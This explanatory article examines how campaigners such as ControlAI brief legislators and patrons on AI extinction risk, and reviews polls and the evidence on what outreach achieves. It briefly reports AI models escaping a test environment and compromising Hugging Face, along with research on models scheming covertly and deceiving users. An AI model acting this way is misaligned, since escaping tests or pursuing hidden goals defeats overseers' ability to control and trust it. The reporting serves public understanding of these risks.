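# How policymakers and wealthy patrons have been approached about the risks of advanced AI, and what has worked

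## What does it mean to reach decision-makers, and what would count as success?

Since about 2009, people worried about advanced artificial intelligence have tried to win over decision-makers and patrons. Decision-makers are legislators, their staff, ministers and senior officials. Patrons are wealthy people or foundations that fund work on AI risk or use their influence for the cause. The usual methods are briefings, closed-door meetings, demonstrations of what AI systems can do, and requests for money. In a briefing, an advocate or expert meets privately with a politician or an aide to explain the issue. A closed-door meeting is an invitation-only gathering of several people, with little or no public record.

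By the autumn of 2026, legislators in both London and Washington had introduced bills to ban the most powerful AI outright, but neither bill had become law. It is hard to tell how much the outreach influenced these events, and much of the difficulty is in deciding what to count.

### What the warnings are about

Superintelligence means AI that would outperform the best humans at virtually all mental tasks. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 definition, an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" in virtually every domain of interest. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, an October 2025 open letter calling for a prohibition, uses nearly the same definition.

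Legislators have defined superintelligence in other ways. Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* includes any system that matches human performance across a broad range of tasks, which is a much lower bar than beating the best people at nearly everything. It also includes systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The British bill, which the campaign group ControlAI drafted and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced, covers AI that can seriously damage national security by displacing, subverting or getting round the authorities, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). It has no intelligence test. So two legislators can both support "a ban on superintelligence" but mean rather different systems.

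Extinction risk is the possibility that advanced AI causes the death of all humans. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* quotes a post in which Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at the AI company Anthropic, put his personal estimate of this risk above 10% within the next decade. Many experts disagree. According to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some researchers find extinction plausible, while others think AI will never acquire the necessary abilities, or that monitoring would catch dangerous behaviour in time.

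Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly describes it as AI operating outside human control "with no clear path to regaining control". Most arguments for extinction risk include loss of control as a step, but it could happen without killing anyone. Bengio and colleagues argue that it requires three things at once: a system able to undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability, and a deployment that gives the system the chance to do so.

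In February 2026 they judged that existing systems were not capable enough. But in July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and compromised Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told MPs that the AI Security Institute, the government's body for studying advanced AI, thought AI capabilities could outpace people's ability to oversee them, though it was not certain (Associated Press, *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, 2026). An escape from a test is still not loss of control in the sense above, as long as people can shut the system down afterwards.

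### The sentence that later outreach leans on

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a signed, one-sentence statement: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..."

The signatories of the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI mattered more than its wording. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists the heads of three leading AI companies (Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic), the two most cited computer scientists (Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio), writers of standard textbooks, professors at Chinese universities, and specialists in pandemics, climate and nuclear technology. Leaders at Meta did not sign. A few politicians signed, including the US congressman Ted Lieu and Kersti Kaljulaid, a former president of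 Estonia. Some very rich people also signed, including Bill Gates and, according to the list in *Social proof of existential risks from AGI*, Jaan Tallinn, Dustin Moskovitz and Vitalik Buterin.

On the web page for the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, the organisers explain that they wanted to create common knowledge, which requires people not only to share a view but also to know that the others hold it. The subject is then easier to raise. The statement is a single sentence with no probability, date or policy, which presumably helped people with little else in common to sign it. Because it names no policy, signing it doesn't show support for any particular law.

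Campaigners have used the 2023 statement as a substitute for authority they lack. Leticia García Martínez, who briefed British parliamentarians for ControlAI, found that the bare claim "AI poses an extinction risk" invites the reply "How so?" and leaves the advocate to prove it alone. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, she recommends opening with the statement and handing over the list of names. Some listeners object that chief executives talk up the danger to attract investment. She answers that Hinton left Google to speak freely and that some company employees were willing to give up millions of dollars in equity to do the same. That addresses the signatories' motives but doesn't show that they are right, and a legislator persuaded mainly by a list of names may be swayed by another list. At least one of the executives has kept to his position. Amodei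 said in September 2026 that badly managed AI could be a risk to humanity as a whole, according to Global News' *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up*.

### Whom campaigners approach

A legislator can vote, put questions to ministers, propose an amendment or introduce a bill. In Britain, a backbencher (a member with no government post) can do all of this but cannot commit the government to anything. Legislators' staff cannot vote, but they often decide what reaches the legislator. McKee (2023), in *MPs’ staff, the unsung heroes*, describes them as gatekeepers who also supply policy advice and research.

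Ministers and senior officials control the government's position and its machinery. In announcements at the end of November 2026, for example, Burnham set up a cabinet committee on AI with himself as chair and promised to put AI at the top of the agenda when Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. His information came from inside government, through the AI Security Institute, and from inside the industry, through conversations with Amodei and Hassabis.

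Outside campaigners seldom meet ministers. In an assessment on the Effective Altruism Forum, lgonza and a co-author counted at least 530 documented ministerial meetings with AI companies and their allies between late 2024 and the end of 2025, against about one for ControlAI. As they admit, the comparison is uneven because ControlAI was mostly seeking meetings with backbenchers and peers (members of the House of Lords).

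Patrons have no formal power over policy, but they can pay for researchers, campaign staff, advertising or election spending without asking a committee. They also know other rich people, and politicians tend to return their calls.

### Why legislators depend on outsiders

Most British MPs have very few staff. The Institute for Government's *What support are MPs given to do their jobs?* reports that about three-quarters of MPs employed the equivalent of three to five full-time staff in 2020. Between them, these staff handle legislation, research, press, the MP's diary and casework, which means helping individual constituents with problems such as benefits or housing.

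Staffing budgets have grown since. The Independent Parliamentary Standards Authority (IPSA), which funds MPs' offices, allows £276,540 for staff in 2026–27 for a member outside London and £296,080 for one in the London area, according to its *Consultation on the framework for setting MPs' budgets* (2026). The non-London figure was £155,930 in 2019–20. The current sum is based on a notional office of five, though many members employ more, Nichols told the Commons in March (*Independent Parliamentary Standards Authority*, 2026).

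More money has not obviously meant more time for policy. That same month, IPSA's chief executive told MPs that casework had grown in volume and complexity since the 2024 election, and that the new budget would not fund an extra post in every office (Speaker's Committee for the Independent Parliamentary Standards Authority, *IPSA's Main Estimate and Business Plan 2026-27*, 2026). Some offices now have ten or more staff within the same budget, many of them part-time. Members of the House of Lords often have less help than MPs, and some have no dedicated staff.

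MPs have impartial help. The House of Commons Library publishes briefings and answers members' confidential questions, and the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology advises on scientific matters. Some parties also pool staff money to run shared research units. But MPs have to know what to ask the Library, and few did on AI. García Martínez estimated that 80–85% of the parliamentarians she met up to May 2025 were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly through occasional use of a chatbot. A stranger who offers such an MP a free 45-minute explanation fills a gap. A technology company's lobbyist can fill the same gap, and several members told her that they heard from these lobbyists far more often.

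### A ladder of outcomes

Outreach to decision-makers can succeed at five levels, and it's easy to mistake a lower level for a higher one. The first is access, when someone agrees to a meeting. The second is understanding, and a fair test of it is whether the listener can later explain the concern in their own words and say what would follow if it were true. The third is public endorsement, when a decision-maker openly supports a statement, campaign or bill. Campaigners often report a conversion rate, the share of people briefed who then endorse. The fourth is formal action, which includes bills, amendments and debates. The fifth is enacted policy, a rule in force.

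ControlAI's sequence, as lgonza describes it, runs from outreach to briefing, sign-up, public statement and parliamentary action. It has no separate step for understanding, and it ends one step before enacted policy.

Winning support from some legislators is far from changing law or government policy. In spring 2026 Sobel proposed an amendment giving ministers emergency power to shut down data centres or AI systems. Eleven MPs supported it but the government did not, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*. The government later rejected the idea of such a switch. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that when more than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham in September to back Sobel's bill to ban superintelligence, No 10 replied that a ban was not the right approach. Bills from individual members rarely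 become law in Britain, and MPs often use them to press the government instead. The two American bills were introduced on 23 and 24 September and then went to committees, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*.

Decision-makers also don't always take these steps in order. Burnham turned down the ban but, eleven weeks later, announced a cabinet committee and a proposed international compact on AI safety. Both go further than a signature would, though neither binds any AI company yet.

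For patrons, the lower levels of success are the same as for policymakers: taking a meeting, understanding the argument, and perhaps signing a public letter. The top two levels are instead the money given and what it paid for. These are separate because a large grant can go to work that another funder would have supported, or to work that achieves nothing.

### Why success is hard to measure

Some legislators who accept a meeting about AI risk are already curious or worried, and others have a colleague who recommended it. This selection effect makes any conversion rate overstate how persuasive the briefing was. lgonza and the co-author remove the most obvious form of it by excluding politicians who supported the campaign before the meeting, but they still count those who had not signed but were ready to. Some politicians signed by email without any meeting, so for at least a few of them a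 request was enough.

Politeness also makes success hard to judge. García Martínez observes that British parliamentarians and their staff are too polite to tell a visitor that a meeting was a waste of time. She therefore ignores compliments and looks for actions, such as an endorsement, an introduction to a colleague, or an offer to sponsor an event. This is sensible, but actions don't reliably show what someone believes either. A member may sign an endorsement as a courtesy or because constituents wrote in, while a thoroughly alarmed minister may sign nothing because ministers are expected to hold to the government's line.

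Most of the published figures come from the campaigners or their friends. García Martínez was describing her own work. The two Effective Altruism Forum authors belong to a group that collaborates with ControlAI; they declare the conflict of interest and say that ControlAI could comment on their draft. This doesn't make the numbers false, and a public list of signatories is easy to check. The causal claim is weaker because it depends on what the signatories would have done if nobody had called.

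That missing quantity is the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the outreach. Suppose a campaign invites 100 legislators, 40 attend a briefing, and 20 of those endorse its statement. The conversion rate is 20 out of 40, or 50%, but the briefing's actual effect is the number of endorsements minus the number that would have come anyway, divided by the number of legislators who attended.

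| Of the 20, would have endorsed anyway | Endorsements the briefing added | Effect among the 40 who attended | Effect across the 100 invited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 50 points | 20 points |
| 5 | 15 | 37.5 points | 15 points |
| 15 | 5 | 12.5 points | 5 points |

In every row, the campaigners see 40 attend and 20 endorse. If the whole effort cost £60,000, also an invented figure, each added endorsement cost £3,000, £4,000 or £12,000, depending on how many of the 20 would have endorsed without the campaign, which nobody observed.

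Comparing attenders with the people who stayed away doesn't correct the estimate. If 3 of the 60 absentees (5%) endorse the statement over the same months, compared with 50% of attenders, the briefing seems to raise endorsement by 45 percentage points. But in the bottom row, 15 of the 40 attenders (37.5%) would have endorsed it without a briefing, so the true effect is 12.5 points, less than a third of that estimate. In a field experiment, researchers avoid this problem by choosing at random whom to contact, so the two groups start out alike on average.

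The count can also understate the effect of outreach. A briefing that produces no signature may still influence a vote a year later or reach a colleague who didn't attend. Some endorsements that would have come anyway also come sooner because somebody asked, which has some value if timing matters.

Outside events change how many lawmakers would endorse a campaign's position without being briefed. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning that AI could kill everyone. Miotti, whose organisation ControlAI runs its own outreach campaign, credited that warning with waking up lawmakers around the world in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*. When ControlAI began contacting British parliamentarians in December 2024, only one sitting legislator anywhere, Lieu, had signed a statement on AI extinction risk, and few would have volunteered an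 endorsement. Many more might have done so after the summer and autumn of 2026, so twenty signatures from early 2025 are better evidence that briefings work than twenty from the weeks after Coxon resigned.

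## What do politicians and voters think about advanced AI?

The number of legislators who would endorse a campaign unprompted depends on what they already think about AI and what they believe their voters want. Researchers have seldom asked them, and the two most useful surveys of politicians are more than three years old.

### Surveys of politicians

*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports two surveys that put the same questions to elected officials of American counties, municipalities and townships. The first reached 524 officials in the spring of 2022, about six months before ChatGPT's release, and the second reached 504 in May and June 2023, about six months after. Support for government regulation of AI rose from 56% to 74%. It rose most among Republicans, from 43% to 68%, and from 75% to 84% among Democrats.

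The officials also became more pessimistic about AI's long-run effects. In 2022, 37% expected its overall effect up to the year 2100 to be positive and 35% expected it to be negative. A year later, 22% expected it to be positive and 55% negative. ChatGPT and the publicity around it probably caused the shift, though Hatz and colleagues say they can't rule out other influences in the same months. The shift came well before ControlAI began contacting legislators at the end of 2024, so opinion among politicians can evidently change this much in a year without a campaign of that kind.

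The officials who wanted AI regulated in 2023 may not have been worried about the same things as the campaigners. Most officials surveyed expected AI to increase surveillance (83%) and misinformation (69%) and to weaken data security (64%). The most popular policies were stricter data privacy rules (80%), retraining for workers (76%) and rules to make deployed AI systems safe, robust and fair (72%). None of the survey's headline results is about extinction risk or loss of control.

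Democratic and Republican officials expected similar effects from AI but disagreed more about what government should do. So a campaigner who persuades a Republican official that AI is dangerous may still have to persuade them to support legislation. Just over half of the officials (52%) said they were not well enough informed to make decisions about AI, while 30% said they were.

British MPs were no more confident. The pollster YouGov questioned 108 of them between 3 and 31 May 2023. According to Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023), 44% felt optimistic about AI, but only 23% felt they understood what it meant for citizens and society. The news site DIGIT reports that 67% were uncomfortable with the spread of AI-generated content, and 46% with AI making decisions on credit scores and insurance premiums. A sample of 108 has a margin of error of about nine percentage points, so small gaps between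 these figures mean little.

Both surveys are out of date. YouGov finished its interviews the day after the Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction risk, and the 2024 general election replaced about half of the House of Commons. The American officials sat on councils and county boards, not in Congress. The surveys are best used as a baseline for what politicians thought before many of them had received briefings on superintelligence.

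### What members of Congress say in public

Newer surveys of national legislators are hard to find, but it is also possible to collect what legislators have already said. In *What Washington Says About AGI*, a post on the internet forum LessWrong, one writer used language models to do this for every sitting member of Congress for a few hundred dollars. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people across most mental tasks.

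The model Claude Sonnet 4.5 first searched the web for each member's statements on AI and saved quotations and notes. A second model, GPT-4o, then read the material and scored each member on how seriously they took AGI, how much they worried about a danger to humanity as a whole, and how far competition with China drove their views. On the China scale, 0 meant the member didn't mention China or think it relevant, 50 meant competition with China was one motive among others, and 100 meant it was the only motive. The writer then plotted the scores against a standard measure of how liberal or conservative each member is.

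Claude found no substantial statement about AI from 151 members, more than a quarter of Congress. Only about 20 members of Congress appeared to take AGI seriously. The 21 named in the post were split evenly between the parties, with ten Democrats, ten Republicans and the independent senator Bernie Sanders.

On AGI, seven of the 21, six of them Republicans, were concerned only or mainly with losing a race to China. For them, the prospect of very powerful AI is a reason to build it sooner. An advocate who convinces a legislator that AI will become extremely capable, but not that people might lose control of it, could therefore create another supporter of the race. China was the common theme in both parties, although the most conservative members were more likely to talk only about it.

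Most of the members with the highest scores for concern about humanity were Democrats, but the writer says the graph of these scores looks mostly like noise. Three of the members who were strongest on safety have some technical training. Bill Foster is a physicist who programmed neural networks in the 1990s, Ted Lieu has a computer science degree, and Don Beyer enrolled in a master's course in machine learning in his seventies. With only three people, concern could as easily have led to knowledge as knowledge to concern, and Beyer may have enrolled because he was already interested.

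The scores are rough. The writer checked a sample and thought them reasonable. Averaging over the different scores that GPT-4o considered likely reduced the noise, but it doesn't guarantee that the scores are right. Some are based on only a few statements, such as the score for Jill Tokuda, a Democrat from Hawaii. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the scoring was almost certainly done before the alarm of September 2026.

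A larger problem is that public statements are a poor guide to beliefs or votes. One commenter who works in policy warned that some of the politicians who talk most fluently about an issue are also the most captured by special interests. A member can express concern about AI and still vote against every bill on it, since every bill has some flaw to object to. Some of the 151 may have had strong views but no occasion to state them publicly. The figure of 20 counts only members on the record, and nobody knows how many others were privately worried or how many of the 20 would have voted for a restriction.

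### What voters tell pollsters

Pollsters have measured American public opinion far more often. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania surveyed 1,330 adult citizens for a study it released in May 2026. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The government hasn't done enough to regulate AI, most Americans say*, nearly two-thirds thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, including majorities in both parties. Fewer than two in ten expected AI to be good for the country over the next decade, and more than twice as many expected it to be bad. Medical research was the only area where most people (57%) expected benefits.

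Several more polls followed the public warnings of September 2026. The pollster AP-NORC interviewed 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) gives the main results, and *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) adds detail. In October, ABC News, the Washington Post and the pollster Ipsos asked about particular risks (The Pulse of NH, *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*). The table gives the answers to some of the questions.

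| Question put to US adults | Answer | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Has government regulated AI too little? (May) | Nearly two-thirds say too little | The Philadelphia Inquirer |
| How fast is AI developing? (September) | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow | Los Angeles Times |
| How important is it that government keeps AI under human control? (September) | About 80% extremely or very important | Los Angeles Times |
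| Is AI good or bad for society? (October) | 57% bad, 42% good | The Pulse of NH |
| Is AI good or bad for you personally? (October) | 49% bad, 50% good | The Pulse of NH |
| Is there a high risk that AI causes human extinction? (October) | 33% say high risk | The Pulse of NH |

None of this shows whether September's warnings changed people's minds, because pollsters asked different questions in May and in the autumn. People were already pessimistic in May.

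Differences between polls can come from the sample or the order of the questions as well as from the wording. Comparisons within the October poll are easier to interpret because the same people answered every question. They were clearly more negative about AI's effect on society than about its effect on them. A third of Americans saw a high risk of human extinction, which came last on the list of risks. By comparison, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, 65% of AI eliminating many jobs, and 62% of people losing the ability to make decisions without AI. Campaigners who cite the one-third figure and opponents who cite the ranking would both be describing the poll accurately.

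It is also unclear what "high risk" means when the outcome is everyone's death. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic puts the chance above 10% within a decade. One person who agreed with him might well call that high, while another who agreed might call it low, so the answers depend partly on how people use the word.

Wording matters even more when pollsters ask about remedies. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans* reports a poll from mid-September in which Americans wanted to slow AI development but not to stop it. Six weeks later, Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, described a study in which over half of US voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI. Both results can be true, because a person can want chatbots and medical AI to continue at a slower pace and also want nobody to build superintelligence. But a legislator would probably conclude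 that a ban was unpopular from the first poll alone and popular from the second alone.

Poll results on data centres, the large computing sites on which AI runs, can depend heavily on how the question is asked. In the Annenberg survey, 49% opposed a new one in their area, 21% supported it, and about 30% took neither side. In early November, EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) cited another poll in which 72% opposed an AI data centre in their community. Opinion had hardened between the two polls, but a poll without an easy middle answer also pushes undecided people to pick a side, so it's hard to say how much of the 23-point difference reflects a real change in opinion.

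Democrats and Republicans differ less on AI than on many other American issues. In the AP-NORC poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. In the October poll, 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction. Similar shares of both parties wanted the government to keep AI under human control and to protect workers.

British polling shows a similar pattern. *Brits Want to Ban 'Smarter Than Human' AI* (Perrigo, 2025) reported in February 2025 that the public wanted far stricter rules than the government did. ControlAI had started writing to parliamentarians only a couple of months earlier, so its briefings can hardly have created that demand.

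### Does it matter to anyone's vote?

Salience is how much an issue matters to a person's vote. Someone may tell a pollster that companies should not build superintelligence but vote entirely on the cost of living, so a politician who ignored that opinion would not lose their vote.

The US midterm elections of 3 November 2026 were a partial test of voters' views on AI, mostly on data centres. Shortly before the vote, an NBC News poll found that only 3% of voters considered AI data centres the most important issue facing the country. Yet in exit polls a majority called them either crucial or a major factor in their vote. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) reports both figures. The figures are compatible because the NBC question allowed one answer, while the exit poll let voters call several issues major factors. When exit pollsters asked for a single top issue, voters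 most often chose the economy, followed by the state of democracy, according to CBS News (2026). An AP-NORC survey before the election also put the economy and living costs well ahead of AI.

Campaigners tend to quote the generous version of the question, while their opponents quote the strict one. The strict version is probably the better guide for a politician deciding whether to spend effort on AI, since effort is limited and the economy will come first. But 3% is not trivial. Reason points out that almost nobody would have given that answer in 2024, and a small group that votes on one issue can matter in a close seat.

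Opponents of data centres won 39 of 41 local ballot measures on the subject, most of which proposed bans, moratoriums or tighter zoning. In earlier surveys by Hatz and colleagues, from 2022 and 2023 combined, 57% of local officials thought it unlikely that they would have to make decisions about AI in the next few years.

A local ballot measure, though, covers a single issue, so voters can decide it without giving up anything else they want. The effect was less obvious in contests between candidates. Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than Democrats who didn't. Reason, a libertarian magazine that favours building data centres, suggests that nearly all candidates had turned against them, so no one could gain an advantage by opposing them. That may be right, but candidates may also have raised the issue when they were already in trouble. The advertising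 data can't distinguish between these explanations.

Voters dislike data centres mainly because they expect higher electricity bills, according to Reason, so not all of these votes were about superintelligence. But CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that most voters thought AI did more harm than good and that these voters opposed a data centre in their community, while those who thought AI would help society were more open to one. Still, a legislator could satisfy many opponents of data centres by making developers pay for their own power, which would do nothing about extinction risk.

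Worried voters also have no obvious party to choose, so for now they have little way of expressing their concern about AI in a general election. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither to do a good job. Matt Levendusky, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, sees an opportunity for whichever party can convince the public that it has the right approach.

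### Do voters' views reach politicians?

American politicians seem to emphasize China more than voters do. China came up in most of the statements that Claude collected from members of Congress. In the AP-NORC poll, slightly less than half of adults said competing with countries such as China was extremely or very important, while about eight in ten said the same of keeping AI under human control.

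The gap is easy to exaggerate because respondents rated each goal separately. They could call all of them important, so the figures don't measure what people would give up. CBS News found in September that most Americans wanted both to slow AI down and to stay ahead of China. If they had to choose, they might side with their representatives. President Trump has presented them with that choice, arguing that a slowdown would give China the advantage.

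Politicians can also be wrong about what their voters think. *Mobilising support when the stakes are high* (Turnbull-Dugarte, Townsley and colleagues) cites Broockman and Skovron (2018), who found that US legislators systematically misjudged their constituents' opinions on several issues. These errors were associated with Republican supporters contacting legislators more often. Nobody appears to have repeated the study for AI, but the same mechanism would apply. If the people who write to a legislator about AI are mostly lobbyists, or mostly campaigners, the legislator will get a distorted picture of what other voters think.

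Voters are not well informed about politicians either. In a large British survey during the Brexit debates of 2019, 36% of respondents didn't know their own MP's position on Brexit. Among respondents in Conservative seats who thought they knew, only a third were right. Brexit was the most heavily reported issue in British politics, so few voters are likely to know where their MP stands on superintelligence, and MPs have little reason to fear that voters will punish them for their position.

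Letters and emails from constituents are the traditional remedy. Turnbull-Dugarte and colleagues tested how to get people to write them in a field experiment with People's Vote, the main campaign for a second Brexit referendum. In the summer of 2019 the campaign had a "Write to your MP" tool on its website. The campaign randomly divided 119,362 supporters whose MPs had not voted for a second referendum into five equal groups. Four groups received slightly different versions of an email asking them to write, and the fifth received no email.

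Of those who got an email, 3.4% wrote to their MP through the tool, compared with 0.1% of those who didn't. The emails produced an estimated 3,344 extra messages to 346 MPs. Traffic on WriteToThem, the most popular independent site for contacting MPs, showed no sign that people would otherwise have written that way. Telling supporters that their MP disagreed with them, or that the matter was urgent, made no difference on average, though past donors wrote more when they learned that their MP disagreed.

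So a mass email gets people to write to their MPs, and it costs almost nothing, but 3,344 messages is only about ten per MP. Between 2002 and 2018, an average of 17% of British people surveyed said they had contacted their MP in the past year, which would be about 12,000 people in a constituency with 70,000 adults. Even if many of them were exaggerating, an MP could easily miss ten emails.

The experiment also ended once the messages were sent, so it did not measure whether any MP changed position. Turnbull-Dugarte and colleagues cite Bergan (2009) and Bergan and Cole (2015) as evidence that contact from constituents can change what legislators do. They also cite research that found representatives can be unresponsive to constituents they disagree with. Replies are a bad measure of influence, since MPs' offices answered 91% of emails in one British experiment.

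ControlAI has used the same technique for extinction risk. Its website helps people write to their representatives. Reporting on the organisation's results from December 2024 to January 2026, Andrea (2026) counted more than 160,000 messages to US and UK lawmakers from more than 30,000 people, or about five per person.

British subscribers to ControlAI's mailing list had sent over 10,000 emails by May 2026, and lgonza and the co-author estimated that these led directly to between 5 and 10 of the 125 endorsements, or one for every 1,000 emails at best and perhaps one for every 2,000 or more. Most of the endorsements came from private briefings. Neither ControlAI's report nor the assessment gives a count of endorsements for the much larger number of messages that presumably went to American lawmakers.

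The estimate of 5 to 10 could be too high or too low. A legislator who signed after an email might have signed anyway if ControlAI's staff had asked. But a dozen emails about superintelligence may also make an office readier to accept a meeting, and the signature is then attributed to the briefing alone. ControlAI could largely settle this by prompting subscribers in randomly chosen constituencies, as People's Vote did with randomly chosen individuals, and comparing what MPs did there with what MPs did elsewhere. It has 200,000 subscribers on its mailing list, though only about 50,000 are British. At the People's Vote response rate, one mailing to all the British subscribers would produce around 1,700 emails, or fewer than three per MP.

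Letter-writing has worked on a much larger scale. In 2005 the environmental group Friends of the Earth launched the Big Ask, a campaign for a binding climate law, and about 200,000 people wrote to their MPs, roughly 300 for each one. 412 MPs, 64% of the House of Commons, signed a motion in support, and the Climate Change Act became law in November 2008. Some political scientists think the letters were pivotal. But Friends of the Earth also had well over 100 staff, a coalition of more than 100 organisations, and an issue that most MPs already accepted as real. Signing such a motion also commits an MP to very little. ControlAI's 10,000 British emails come to about 15 per MP, and they were about a danger that many of the recipients had never heard of.

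## What happens when campaigners brief legislators one at a time?

In May and June 2023 Akash Wasil, who then worked on AI policy at the Center for AI Safety, held 50 to 70 meetings about AI risk with congressional staff in Washington. *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk* is a discussion of how it went between Wasil, under the username Orpheus, and hath. The trip was Wasil's own idea, and he had little political experience beyond student journalism. Before leaving he consulted 10 to 20 people who worked on AI governance. Most of them had never spoken to a congressional staffer. Several encouraged him, and one prominent figure told him not to go.

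He got the meetings easily, by sending a short mass email to staff who handled technology policy. The email mentioned his employer and a response he was drafting to a government consultation on AI accountability. He doubts that any other subject would have drawn so many replies at the time. Most of the people he met were legislative assistants and legislative correspondents, who rank below an office's chief of staff and legislative director.

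He usually began by describing what he was working on, then took questions. Staff asked about extinction, deepfakes, and how to regulate AI without stifling innovation or losing to China. Many asked whether he had draft legislation. His proposal for a licensing regime was in a consultation response of more than 20 pages, and they wanted a short version in the form of a bill. He says he would bring bill text and a one-page summary next time.

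Few staffers found the idea of extinction absurd. Some were already worried about it but did not plan to work on it, and were glad somebody else was. Staffers in about one office in ten told him that their member might introduce AI legislation or play a large part in someone else's. His new contacts introduced him to two members of Congress.

Wasil thinks he had a modest effect, mostly by moving AI up the list for people with many other priorities. He thinks most of the value came from finding allies. He counted about four staffers who cared a lot about extinction risk and were well placed to help advance a bill. They accounted for 6–8% of his meetings.

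One reader, who had tried AI policy work in Washington in 2018 without much success, replied that even this might be too optimistic. The reader said that everyone else with an item on the list is also trying to keep it in front of the staff, and that many offices hire people who are good at pretending to listen. Another advocate met a staffer who nodded through his presentation, asked nothing, and after 20 minutes promised to take his remarks into account. Wasil also doubted that politeness showed real interest, so he gave more weight to the minority who later sent him questions, showed him drafts or introduced him to colleagues.

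### From a cold email to a signature

ControlAI regularly briefs British parliamentarians one at a time and ends each meeting with a request. Leticia García Martínez, who leads the work, began by looking for parliamentarians with a known interest in AI. That was slow, so she also started writing to those with no known interest, and more of them accepted than she expected. She follows up persistently because she thinks people who don't reply usually have full inboxes. She says nobody has been angry with her for this and some have thanked her.

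Before a meeting, she looks up what the member has said in Hansard, the official record of debates. Two ControlAI staff usually attend. They explain the problem in about 45 minutes and ask the member to support a short written statement. They then ask which colleague might be interested and, if that person is hard to reach, request an introduction. Supporters can later speak publicly, put questions to ministers, or sponsor a debate or an amendment.

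British legislators are much easier to meet in person than American ones. García Martínez, in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, counts 140 introductory briefings up to February 2026, only 14 of them with staff alone. Of the 140, 42% were for MPs, 35% for peers, and 22% for members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

She says the first ten supporters were the hardest to win, because nobody wanted to be the first name on the list. The number then grew steadily to about 40 or 50, and then supporters began to bring in colleagues and meetings became easier to get. If she is right, a campaign would look much weaker after its first few months than after a year.

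### What the briefers think works

García Martínez relies heavily on named authorities, including the signatories of the 2023 extinction statement. She also introduces loss of control by quoting Peter Kyle, who told the Munich Security Conference in 2025, when he was the cabinet minister responsible for AI, that losing control of advanced AI would be catastrophic. Governing-party MPs may find it harder to dismiss a claim made by their own minister.

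She also argues that AI developers should have to demonstrate safety first, as companies in other dangerous industries do. Engineers must show that a bridge can bear several times its expected load, and drug companies must complete trials before they sell a medicine. A sceptic has to argue either that these rules are excessive or that AI is unlike bridges and drugs. Both sides can argue that AI is different. An engineer can calculate the load on a bridge, but there is no agreed test for whether a superintelligent system would stay under control, so ControlAI wants a ban rather than a safety certificate.

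Legislators have to be able to repeat the explanation to constituents and journalists, so García Martínez avoids jargon and looks for memorable phrases, such as AI is "grown, not built". Programmers write ordinary software line by line, whereas a neural network learns from data, and inspecting it reveals little about how it works. She found that parliamentarians were very surprised to learn that AI systems can deceive users without any engineer programming them to. As evidence, she uses a paper, a two-minute video of its results and a newspaper article. *Frontier models are capable of in-context scheming* (Meinke, Schoen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models would covertly pursue goals of their own.

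Listeners also need to know what they can do. One parliamentarian interrupted her halfway through to say that they could "go home very aware and still not know what to do". She now mentions possible next steps early in the conversation. Wasil's staffers had wanted the same thing when they asked for a bill.

García Martínez noticed less difference between parties than she had expected. It seemed to matter more whether a legislator had a background in computing, an interest in environmental problems that need international cooperation, or a child working in technology.

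Some of the resistance comes from experience of AI products. A staffer told García Martínez that ChatGPT was only good for chicken recipes, and not very good ones. Other people have already given up, asking how governments could manage something this powerful if they can't keep videos of suicides off the internet. One parliamentarian was confident that a company's board would stop any project with unacceptable risks. Some people assume that a machine must be conscious or evil to scheme against people. García Martínez replies that it only needs to work out that its developers' plan is not the best way to reach its goals.

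Nobody has tested this advice against an alternative. She keeps about 80% of her pitch the same and experiments with the rest, but she has no comparison group, and with only a few dozen meetings it's hard to tell whether a pitch went better because the argument was stronger or because the listener was friendlier. Her description of the objections is probably more reliable than her account of what overcomes them, since she heard the objections directly.

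### Should a briefer say "extinction"?

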